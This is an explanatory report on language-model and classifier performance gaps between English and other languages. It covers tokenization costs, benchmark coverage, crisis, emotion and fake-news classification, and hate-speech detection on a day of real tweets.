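An operator can avoid much of this cost by choosing another model. The Amharic chatbot would cost $49,500 on Google's Gemma 4, which is cheaper per token and whose tokenizer has a ratio of only 2.47 for Amharic. Burkert and colleagues found that, at the same price per token, the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's. For N'Ko, the choice of tokenizer makes little difference, since the ratio is between 8.7 and 8.9 on all four that Somide priced.

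*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) concludes that commercial providers have put more effort into reducing this premium than developers of open models have. It gives Bengali a ratio of 1.56 on GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with about 4.5 on those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which are open models. But the comparison covers only those two open tokenizers, and Somide rates the tokenizer of Gemma 4, another open model, the best available for African languages.

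Script explains much of the pattern. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that small languages in the Latin script have low ratios, while small languages in other scripts have high ones. Tamasheq, a Saharan language, takes far fewer tokens when written in Latin letters instead of its own Tifinagh script. But Yoruba, which also uses Latin letters, has the highest GPT-4o ratio of all the languages in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*. Its tone marks may be part of the reason.

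Tokenizers have improved a lot for widely spoken languages. The ratio for Hindi was 4.78 on GPT-4's tokenizer, which had half as many entries as o200k_base. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports a median ratio of 1.69 to 2.15 across 124 languages, depending on the tokenizer. Tibetan, Dhivehi, Khmer and Lao still have ratios of 10 to 14 on the worst tokenizers.

All these ratios are approximate. *Inherited Weights* (2026) compares two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the same tokenizer gives a ratio of 1.22 for one and 1.15 for the other. A language with a low ratio can also still be expensive if the tokenizer splits English into many tokens too. The tokenizer in Anthropic's fifth generation of Claude models splits the English text into 84,000 tokens where others produce 52,000 to 54,000, so *The Invisible Language Tax* recommends comparing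 prices per document.

Cost is probably not the main problem for crisis response. Imran and colleagues cite a peak of 16,000 tweets a minute. At 30 tokens per English tweet and Somide's price for GPT-5, reading them all would cost $1.20 a minute if they were in English and just under $9 if they were in Amharic. A relief organisation could afford that for the worst hours of a flood. The difference would matter more to a platform that checks every post all year, or to a small company serving Amharic speakers. A single post fits easily in the context window, but a long policy, many examples and a whole thread together may not fit.

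Fragmentation can also reduce how much a model learns. Developers often divide a training corpus among languages by token count, as *ModernELECTRA* did. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English to express the same content, 1% of the corpus's tokens hold a third as much content in that language as in English. A language with little text can therefore have an even smaller share of the content than of the tokens.

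### What English can and can't teach a model about other languages

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every language. This allows cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves results in another.

To predict the next word in a news story about a flood, a model trained on English and Spanish needs to have learned that rising rivers threaten houses, whichever language the story is in. Training tends to reuse the same parameters for both languages, so "flood" and *inundación* produce similar patterns of numbers inside the model. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on labelled English posts to detect requests for help, it learns which patterns go with those requests. A Spanish request produces a similar pattern, so the model can recognise it without having been trained on any labelled Spanish posts.

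The model has to learn from its training data that the two words correspond. Names, numerals, shared vocabulary and similar grammar help, as do documents that contain both languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that mixed-language documents made up about 2% of a corpus of 240 billion tokens. Over 70% of these documents switched between languages, as people do on social media. Another 10% to 20% contained translations, mostly from sources such as dictionaries and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages.

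A model has much less to help it learn Hausa or Amharic than Spanish. Both share fewer words with English, and Amharic also uses a different script. Because there is little text in either language, the model sees each word in few contexts. English grammar is an especially poor guide to some languages because it relies on word order, while they put a lot of information into prefixes and endings. Ruder (2020) points out in *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English* that splitting words into frequent pieces often fails to separate those prefixes and endings properly.

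Transfer can also carry English associations into languages where they don't hold. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a model that associates "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult. A moderation classifier that made this mistake could miss the insult.

### Languages compete for space

Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the ones it already has, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each language needs some of them for its own words and grammar. Related languages can share more of these parameters, so they interfere with each other less. Training time is also limited, so each page of Thai takes the place of a page in another language.

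*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trade-off between multilingual ability and performance in English and Chinese in Ling, a family of Chinese models with up to a trillion parameters. The developers gave languages other than English and Chinese just 4% of the pretraining corpus, and half of that went to Romance languages. This was enough to improve those other languages significantly without lowering the English and Chinese scores. In experiments, Romance and Germanic text did relatively little harm to those scores, but lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, did considerable harm.

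A developer who judges a model mainly by its English and Chinese scores would keep Arabic data to a minimum. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, suggests cleaning up the Arabic data instead. In its experiments on 13 languages, many of the losses that people blame on limited model capacity came from poor data. Improving the English data raised scores in 12 of the 13 languages, by 3.9% on average. Improving the data in the other languages raised English scores by 1.2%. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the Ling results, where the harmful text was of lower quality. Cleaning is less helpful for a language with so little text that a developer needs to keep all of it.

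### Missing labels and missing tests

Developers also need examples of good answers to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, and they need labelled posts to train a classifier. OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, has 61,278 examples in English, 76 in Arabic and none in Urdu or Telugu, according to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

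Nine collections together contain four million examples in Telugu and 15 million in English, but 99.6% of the Telugu examples come from the Aya Collection, which developers produced largely with templates and machine translation. When the same project asked people to write examples themselves, they wrote 8,439 in Telugu and only 3,944 in English, so Telugu speakers could produce the data once someone organised the work.

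A lack of tests is harder to notice than a lack of training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most languages are largely absent from existing evaluations. Africa has had some of the most active work on this. AfroBench covers 15 tasks and 64 African languages, a small fraction of the continent's languages. Shikwambane (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, reports a clear performance gap.

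Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of Oshiwambo in Namibia and Angola, are among the languages without a test of this kind. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes one that researchers were still planning in September 2026. Two large open translation systems, NLLB-200 and MADLAD-400, don't list Oshiwambo, although MADLAD-400 covers 419 languages. If the next version of a popular model gets worse at Oshindonga, its developers probably won't find out.

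Tests in other languages, where they exist, are often translated from English. A translated exam can show whether a model understands formal Yoruba, but an English-speaking examiner chose its questions, and it doesn't include slang or words written without their tone marks. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can follow a Yoruba argument on Facebook.

### How large the gap is in 2026

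The gap between English and some African languages used to be much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results on school science questions translated into five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80.3% correctly in English and 6.1% in Amharic. Random guessing on these multiple-choice questions would get about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o answered 94.8% correctly in English and 71.4% in Amharic, and its lowest score was 65.8%, in Yoruba.

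The gap on this kind of test has nearly closed for the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compares Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions in many subjects. The table below gives each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, come from an earlier version of the page that used a different translation of the questions, so small differences between the years mean little.

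| Language | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.8% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest public model, and its scores in all 14 languages other than English are within 1.5% of its English score. The exact size of such a small gap is uncertain, because Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score when safety filters had blocked them or the model hadn't answered.

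Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model, is much weaker in Yoruba than in English. If it gets 90% of the questions right in English, it gets about 78% right in Yoruba, so it makes more than twice as many mistakes. We would expect this if languages compete for space in a model, because a smaller model has less room for each one, but Anthropic may also have trained the two models differently.

These results suggest that the 14-point gap Azime and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 is out of date for the best models. They also weaken the idea that Yoruba is too hard for language models, because the language has not changed since 2025.

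Models also score well on questions that were not translated from English. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, which takes questions from local academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 93.0% on MILU, a test of cultural knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. But these scores are averages. A model that scored 50% in one of INCLUDE's 44 languages and 91.4% in each of the others would still average 90.5%. The Fable 5.1 system card also states that output quality varies by language.

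Results for translation are less encouraging, as models tend to lose more meaning in languages with less text on the web. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three language models then scored how much meaning survived, and their scores agreed fairly well with those of professional human annotators. Each language's score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, so the amount of web text statistically accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages. (Verma and colleagues also report a link between corpus size and F1 in their six-language experiment.) The correlation doesn't prove that lack of text is the cause, because languages with little text also tend to be unlike English, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

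The penalty for low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive models. But Burkert and colleagues, who tested models released up to June 2026, still considered translations into the lowest-resource languages too poor to use for measuring tokenizers.

Linguists also wrote sentences that depend on rules English doesn't have, and the models had to judge which were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical ones. The linguists had kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so ordinary text would produce fewer mistakes. It also matters little to a rescuer whether a model can spot a wrong suffix in a request for a boat. The result gives more reason for caution to people who judge a model's Finnish by how natural it sounds.

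### Whether better models will be enough

Some of this evidence supports the optimistic view that larger models and cross-lingual transfer will solve the problem without research on particular languages. Yoruba went from 80% to 98.5% of the English score in just over a year. Datology AI's experiments suggest that even work on English data helps other languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.4 translating a sentence from Balinese and Claude Opus 4.6 translating one from Akan, although neither language was on the model's list of supported languages, so these abilities can apparently arise as a by-product.

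Optimists about the gap with English are probably right about how the strongest models handle formal text in Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Swahili. It's less clear that scale explains all of the improvement. Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix that includes synthetic text, and doesn't publish how much of it is in each language. Its developers may have added a lot of Yoruba text, which could account for some of the rise in the Yoruba score. That rise could be measured only because people had translated the exam questions.

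There is much less evidence for rare languages. Even Yoruba, the weakest language in Anthropic's table, has over 50 million speakers, and nothing in the table applies to the 2,191 languages that Joshi and colleagues called the Left-Behinds. One translated sentence in Balinese is encouraging, especially since a model only has to read a language to sort posts, but it is a single example. Transfer also requires some text in the rare language. Making a model larger doesn't add Fijian text to its training data, so someone would have to collect it.

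Price also matters, because an organisation that wants to classify millions of posts will be tempted to use a cheaper model, closer to Haiku 5.5 than to Fable 5.2. The cheaper model still performs much worse in Yoruba than in English.

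## Testing crisis, fake news and emotion classifiers in six languages

Exam questions are very different from the posts that relief organisations and platforms have to sort. Verma and colleagues tested the kind of classifier that social computing researchers were using in 2022 on three of the field's usual tasks, and compared English with five other languages. They also tested whether giving the classifier the picture attached to each post would help.

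In Verma and colleagues' opening example, a text classifier correctly labels "Historic building in Mexico has been destroyed by the earthquake" as infrastructure damage. A classifier labels the same sentence in Spanish "not humanitarian", so anyone searching for damage reports would miss it. Adding the accompanying photo corrects the Spanish label.

### Three English datasets, translated five times

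Verma and colleagues needed datasets of posts with both text and a picture. They had none in other languages, so they started with three in English.

| Task | Material | Categories | Examples | Of which test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Tweets from seven disasters in 2017 | Damage; rescue, volunteering or donations; affected people; other relevant information; not humanitarian | 7,216 | 955 |
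| Fake news | Headlines about politics and entertainment | Fake, real | 13,244 | 2,687 |
| Emotion | Reddit posts | Creepy, gore, happy, rage | 3,207 | 318 |

The crisis dataset, CrisisMMD, covers three hurricanes, two earthquakes, a wildfire and floods. About 53% of its tweets are labeled "not humanitarian" and only 1% are about affected people. The labels in the fake news dataset come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop, and 21% of the headlines are fake.

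Verma and colleagues removed links, emoticons and symbols such as # from the English texts, then translated them into Spanish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Hindi with MarianNMT, the engine behind Microsoft Translator. This gave each dataset six versions with the same pictures and labels. People who knew both languages rated a sample of the translations at about 4 out of 5 for quality and slightly higher for preserving the meaning.

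The team fine-tuned a compressed version of multilingual BERT, which covers about a hundred languages, and six models each pretrained mainly on a single language: DistilBERT for English, BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, BERTimbau for Portuguese, ChineseBERT and HindiBERT. They trained each classifier on labelled texts in the language it would be tested on, so the experiment didn't depend on cross-lingual transfer from English labels.

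### English came first every time

The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten training runs. The fake news scores measure how well the model finds the fakes. The scores for the other two tasks are averages over the categories.

| Language | Crisis, single-language | Crisis, multilingual | Fake news, single-language | Fake news, multilingual | Emotion, single-language | Emotion, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
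| English | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Portuguese | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

English scores higher in all 30 comparisons, but they reuse the same posts, so they aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence. The gap varies a lot. French scores only 0.02 below English on crisis posts, while multilingual BERT scores 0.23 lower in Hindi than in English.

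Verma and colleagues summarise the gaps with the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from English. For each of the other five languages, d is the English F1 minus that language's F1:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²) / 5)

For the single-language crisis models, the differences are 0.07, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their squares add up to 0.0169. Dividing by five gives 0.0034, and the square root of that is 0.058, which rounds to 0.06.

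RMSD gives large gaps extra weight because it squares them. The multilingual crisis model has an RMSD of 0.11, but Hindi accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum of squares. Without Hindi, the RMSD would be about 0.06, the same as for the single-language models. So multilingual BERT was somewhat worse in four of the languages and very bad in Hindi.

The multilingual scores roughly follow the amount of pretraining text in each language. Multilingual BERT had the most text in English, followed by French, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Hindi. The fake news scores follow that order, with one tie, and on the other two tasks only Spanish is out of order. As in Burkert and colleagues' translation test, this doesn't prove that lack of text causes the lower scores, because Chinese and Hindi, which had the least text, also use different scripts from the rest.

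The single-language scores are harder to interpret because different groups built the models, with different data. HindiBERT may simply be a weak model, but the English model, DistilBERT, is a compressed version of BERT, so its size doesn't explain why English scored highest. The multilingual comparison avoids these differences by using one model for all six languages, and English still scores highest.

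### Nobody wrote the Spanish tweets

CrisisMMD's tweets about earthquakes in Mexico and Iran are all in English, so the Spanish tweets about Mexico in this experiment are machine translations. The Hindi fake news also consists of translated American headlines, including gossip about Prince Harry's wedding. A classifier that does well on these might still miss a rumour circulating in Hindi.

Translation could bias the comparison in either direction. A bad translation can lose the words that justified the label, which makes the other languages look worse than they are. But translated tweets leave out slang and misspellings, which could make the other languages look better.

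*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) illustrates the first problem. On a test that leading models solve almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French, and some models did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu. Models from different companies also tended to struggle in the same languages. Weak French is unlikely to explain all of these results, and the paper attributes much of the apparent gap to translation errors and details of the scoring.

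To check whether machine-translation errors explained the gap between English and the other languages, Verma and colleagues had people translate 200 of the crisis test posts into each language and ran the trained classifiers on those translations. The single-language models scored 0.68 in English and between 0.61 and 0.64 in the other languages. The RMSD was 0.05, compared with 0.06 on the machine-translated posts, so errors in the test translations can't explain most of the gap.

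Errors in the training translations might still explain the gap between English and the other languages. The English classifiers were trained on human-written tweets, while the others were trained on machine translations and tested on human translations. None of the experiment's comparisons between English and another language controls for this difference.

The 200 posts are also a very small sample for a five-category average. If 1% of them are about affected people, as in the full dataset, that category contains about two posts but counts for a fifth of the score. A classifier that finds both posts and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 1 for the category. If it misses one, that F1 drops to 0.67 and its overall score drops by 0.07, more than the whole gap between English and the other languages. Using the same posts in every language removes some of this noise, but a difference of 0.01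 on this test is still too small to be meaningful.

All five languages are high-resource by Verma and colleagues' standard. They acknowledge that their method wouldn't work for low-resource languages, because machine translation of the posts would be too poor. The experiment has no direct bearing on Hausa or Amharic.

### Adding the pictures

A picture of a collapsed building looks the same whatever language its caption is in, so Verma and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the pictures alone. They started from VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs.

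Verma and colleagues then removed the final decision step from both classifiers, so that the text classifier turns a post into a list of 768 numbers and the image classifier turns the picture into a list of 256. They joined the two lists end to end and trained a small network to choose a category from the resulting 1,024 numbers. If the Spanish text fits "damage" and "not humanitarian" about equally well, the numbers from the picture can determine which one the network chooses.

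The table shows the RMSD from English before and after they added pictures.

| Task | Single-language, text | Single-language, text and picture | Multilingual, text | Multilingual, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Fake news | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Emotion | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Adding pictures to the single-language crisis models raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.73 in English, from 0.64 to 0.72 in Spanish and from 0.63 to 0.68 in Hindi. The Hindi model with pictures still scored below the English model without them. The largest gain was for multilingual BERT in Hindi, from 0.47 to 0.64.

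On the human-translated posts, pictures did less to narrow the gap between English and the other languages for the single-language models. Every score rose again, but English gained 0.04 and the other languages gained 0.05 on average, so the RMSD fell only from 0.05 to 0.04. For the multilingual model, Verma and colleagues report a fall from 0.15 to 0.06. The starting point is 0.13 when calculated from their published F1 scores, but the improvement is still large, and much of it is again in Hindi.

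Some of the gain from adding pictures may have come from the combined classifier's design, which included several layers that the text classifier lacked. On fake news, the image classifier was nearly useless, with an F1 of 0.15, yet adding pictures raised the Spanish single-language score from 0.54 to 0.59. Verma and colleagues don't report how the added layers would have performed with the text alone.

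The emotion results are stranger, because pictures alone scored 0.94, while the best combination of pictures and text scored 0.85. A well-trained combined model should do about as well as one using only the better input, because it can learn to ignore the other, but this one did worse in all six languages. Using only the pictures would have closed the language gap on this dataset, with a score of 0.94 for every language. That works because "gore" and "creepy" mostly describe pictures. It wouldn't help with a Reddit post in which someone writes that they can't cope any more.

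Many posts have no picture, and Verma and colleagues' datasets leave them out. If the woman on the roof in the earlier example sent a photo of the water, it could get her post into the right category, but it wouldn't show her street name.

People also interpret pictures differently, as Verma and colleagues point out. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that white lanterns suggest mourning in East Asia but can look peaceful or even festive to people elsewhere. They collected 400 scenarios with pictures, translated the text into six languages besides English, and had native speakers of each language choose among 14 emotions. All 15 models they tested with pictures agreed most often with either the English or the Spanish speakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best on average, matched the English speakers' choice 50% of the time but the Japanese and Chinese speakers'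 choices 29% of the time.

Dai and colleagues chose scenarios on which cultures were likely to differ, so ordinary posts would produce smaller differences. The problem is also worse for emotions than for disasters, since people everywhere can recognise a flooded street. Adding pictures seems useful for crisis posts that have them, but doubtful for judging how somebody feels.

### Emotion in posts that people wrote

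Larger collections of text with labels from fluent speakers have since become available. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, mostly low-resource ones. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, and could choose several. Many of the texts are posts from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube or Weibo. Where the team couldn't find enough posts, as in Yoruba, they used news.

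Much of this data went into a public competition, which Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. More than 700 people registered. Teams could use any model, and the most successful team combined several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the best F1 score in nine of the languages, first when teams could train on labelled texts in that language and then when they could use only labels from other languages.

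| Language | With labels in the language | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Latin American Spanish | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Hausa | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Chinese | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.683 | 0.629 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 0.210 |

Hindi, last in nearly every column of Verma and colleagues' results, replaces English at the top, partly because the Hindi test is easier. Annotators made up most of the Hindi sentences when asked to express emotion about a given topic, and 77% of the Hindi test sentences have exactly one emotion, compared with 39% in English. The English data also has no "disgust" category. With texts this different, we can't use the scores to rank the languages precisely.

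They do show that classifiers don't necessarily score lower in languages other than English. The results for Hausa are especially encouraging. Hausa has far less text on the web than Chinese or Portuguese, and its data includes real tweets, but teams still reached 0.751.

Yoruba, Swahili and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, are far behind, and the Swahili result suggests that the models are not the only reason. Thousands of labelled Swahili training texts barely helped the best teams. They would have helped more if the models had merely needed more examples. Half of the Swahili test texts express no emotion, and only three people labelled each one. The texts may be hard to judge, or the labels may be inconsistent.

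*BRIGHTER* created its Emakhuwa data by translating news headlines from its Mozambican Portuguese data and checking the translations. The two tests therefore have nearly the same content, but the best F1 was 0.548 in Portuguese and 0.325 in Emakhuwa. Unlike the gap with Hindi, this one can't be explained by easier sentences. It is strong evidence that the systems of early 2025 were much worse at Emakhuwa itself, though flaws in the translations could account for some of the gap.

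The gap between English and Spanish seems to have closed. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested recent systems on ten social media datasets in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Two of the collections have both English and Spanish tweets, so they allow a fairer comparison of the two languages. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model given only a written instruction, and for a smaller multilingual model fine-tuned on each dataset.

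| Collection | Language | GPT-6 Luna | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoEvent | English | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| EmoEvent | Spanish | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| SemEval-2018 | English | 0.784 | 0.797 |
| SemEval-2018 | Spanish | 0.838 | 0.816 |

Spanish is ahead in all four comparisons. The fine-tuned model is the more informative case because it works much like the 2022 models. But it builds on XLM-R, a stronger base than multilingual BERT, and was trained on tweets originally written in Spanish. Either change could explain why Spanish no longer trails.

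The choice of dataset now matters more than the language, at least among these five languages. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.789 on one English dataset and 0.563 on another. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on a different one, the best training data was often the same collection in another language, such as Spanish EmoEvent for English EmoEvent. How annotators understood labels such as "anger" seems to have mattered more than the language of the tweets.

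This makes the shortage of labelled posts less serious than it was in 2022. On average, GPT-6 Luna did about as well without labelled examples as the fine-tuned model did with them (0.706 and 0.717), and it cost about two cents per thousand posts. The exception was an English dataset with nearly 25,000 training examples, where the fine-tuned model did much better. But all five languages are European and high-resource, so these results are no basis for predicting performance in Yoruba.

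### Fake news since 2022

Uneven tests also weaken comparisons of misinformation detectors. *MFMDQwen* (2026), on financial misinformation, reports almost perfect scores for most models in Bengali and attributes them to a small, easy dataset.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *PolyTruth* (2025) compared five multilingual models on false statements and found that XLM-R and RemBERT performed well in low-resource languages. In *MultiCaption* (2026), which uses pairs of claims about images, a fine-tuned Mistral model was the most accurate in every language with enough data to compare. Another model's accuracy dropped sharply in some languages, so a study that tested only that model would have reported a big language gap.

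In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, and asked whether each was true. Half of the claims were true. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

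Every model did better in English than in the other languages, by 0.046 on average. The gaps were 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than chance. When a model judged a claim correctly in English, it got the same claim wrong in another language about 16% of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined whether the models' wrong answers came from missing information or from information that was present but unused. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a claim was true from the numbers inside the model. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe scored 0.871, so the information was there even though the model's answers were close to random. Across all eight models, a little over half of the gap came from weaker information inside the model, and the rest came from the step that turns that information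 into an answer.

The second part could be fixed without retraining. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of 750 claims in English and in each other language, then calculated a shift and rotation that aligned them. Applying this correction while the model was running raised Llama-3B's Arabic score to 0.841 and closed three quarters of the average gap. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of translated claims, a modest requirement for Arabic but much harder to meet for Emakhuwa.

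These comparisons are better matched than Verma and colleagues' translated headlines, and they suggest a smaller gap, concentrated in small models. However, the claims are all tidy statements in parallel versions rather than social media posts. Some are encyclopedia facts, although the gap was just as wide for the news claims. The eight models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the average gap of 0.046 may overstate the gap for the strongest models of late 2026.

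## Finding hate speech in one day of tweets

Half of the claims in Ahmad and colleagues' fact-checking test were false, but hate speech is much rarer on a real platform, where moderators have to find it among many posts that break no rules. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on a random sample of tweets. The scores were far lower than on the usual research datasets. They were lowest on average for non-European languages, although English was also near the bottom.

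### Labelling 240,000 tweets

Tonneau and colleagues drew their sample from all of the about 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours around 21 September 2022. They removed retweets and randomly selected 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They selected another 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), using the locations people give in their profiles.

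HateDay includes only languages that already had a published hate speech dataset. That ruled out Japanese, which accounted for 21% of original tweets, three times the share of Spanish. HateDay therefore has no results for the languages that hate speech researchers have neglected most.

Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people for a characteristic such as their race, gender, religion or politics. "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful, while "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is only offensive. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, a high figure partly because most tweets are obviously neutral.

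On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so any score for Kenya is very uncertain.

### Average precision, and why rare categories are hard

Most classifiers give each post a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is high enough to flag it. Average precision measures performance without choosing that threshold. To calculate it, sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. At each hateful post, work out the precision so far, meaning the share of posts down to that point that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of those values:

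AP = (1/H) × Σ (k / rₖ)

H is the number of hateful posts and rₖ is the position of the k-th hateful post in the list. If a list has three hateful posts, in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60.

If 0.7% of posts are hateful and a classifier ranks them at random, about 0.7% of the posts above any point in the ranking will be hateful, so its average precision will be about 0.7%. On a dataset where half the posts are hateful, the same classifier would score about 50%.

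The rarity of hate speech is also a problem for good classifiers. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others would label 20,000 posts.

| Share that is hateful | Hateful posts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many research datasets | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1.7%, as in India | 340 | 306 | 1,966 | 13.5% |
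| 0.4%, as in English | 80 | 72 | 1,992 | 3.5% |

The classifier is equally good at telling hateful posts from others in all three rows.

### Scores on real tweets

For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers. They also tested the Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, and two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, which they gave only a written instruction. They ran all of these on HateDay, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of short test posts that each check one ability, such as recognising that someone is quoting hate to condemn it.

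Across all models and places, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. One Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on the academic data and 3.5% on real tweets. The academic data was probably very similar to the classifier's training data.

Much of the overall drop occurs because hate speech is rare in a day of tweets. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck's templates to Southeast Asian languages, and 68% of the generated test cases are hateful. If HateCheck has a similar mix, random guessing would score about 68% on it, so 87.2% would be only a modest improvement. The 9.4% score on HateDay is about 13 times what random guessing would achieve, but it's still far too low to trust.

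The 9.4% includes some very weak models, so the best model in each place gives a fairer picture.

| Tweets | Best model | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 37.7% (± 6.0) |
| Spanish | Perspective | 34.1% (± 6.2) |
| German | Open classifier | 19.3% (± 5.0) |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 14.5% (± 6.9) |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 11.1% (± 5.9) |
| Arabic | Perspective | 10.2% (± 5.6) |
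| English | Perspective | 10.1% (± 3.5) |
| Turkish | Perspective | 6.5% (± 3.8) |
| India | Perspective | 42.9% (± 5.8) |
| Nigeria | Open classifier | 30.9% (± 1.3) |
| United States | Perspective | 12.3% (± 3.4) |
| Kenya | Perspective | 9.1% (± 6.1) |

The five European languages average 23.1%, compared with 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. That fits the expected pattern, but French and Spanish account for most of the difference. English is level with Arabic, even though it has more labelled hate speech data than any other language in the study.

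Scores also differ widely between countries that share a language. Perspective scored 42.9% on tweets from India and 12.3% on tweets from the United States, though the Indian sample may include some tweets in other languages because sorting by location is imprecise. On Nigerian tweets, Perspective scored 8.6%, while a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%. That classifier had an advantage because Tonneau and colleagues based their annotation guidelines partly on its developers' definition of hate.

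### How much of the pattern is prevalence

Hateful tweets made up 0.4% of the English sample, 0.5% of the American one and 1.7% of the Indian one. Dividing each average precision by the matching prevalence shows that Perspective was about 25 times better than chance in all three. The gap between India and the United States may therefore be mostly due to hate being more common in the Indian tweets. This correction is rough, and it slightly understates performance where hate is more common, because average precision can't go above 100%.

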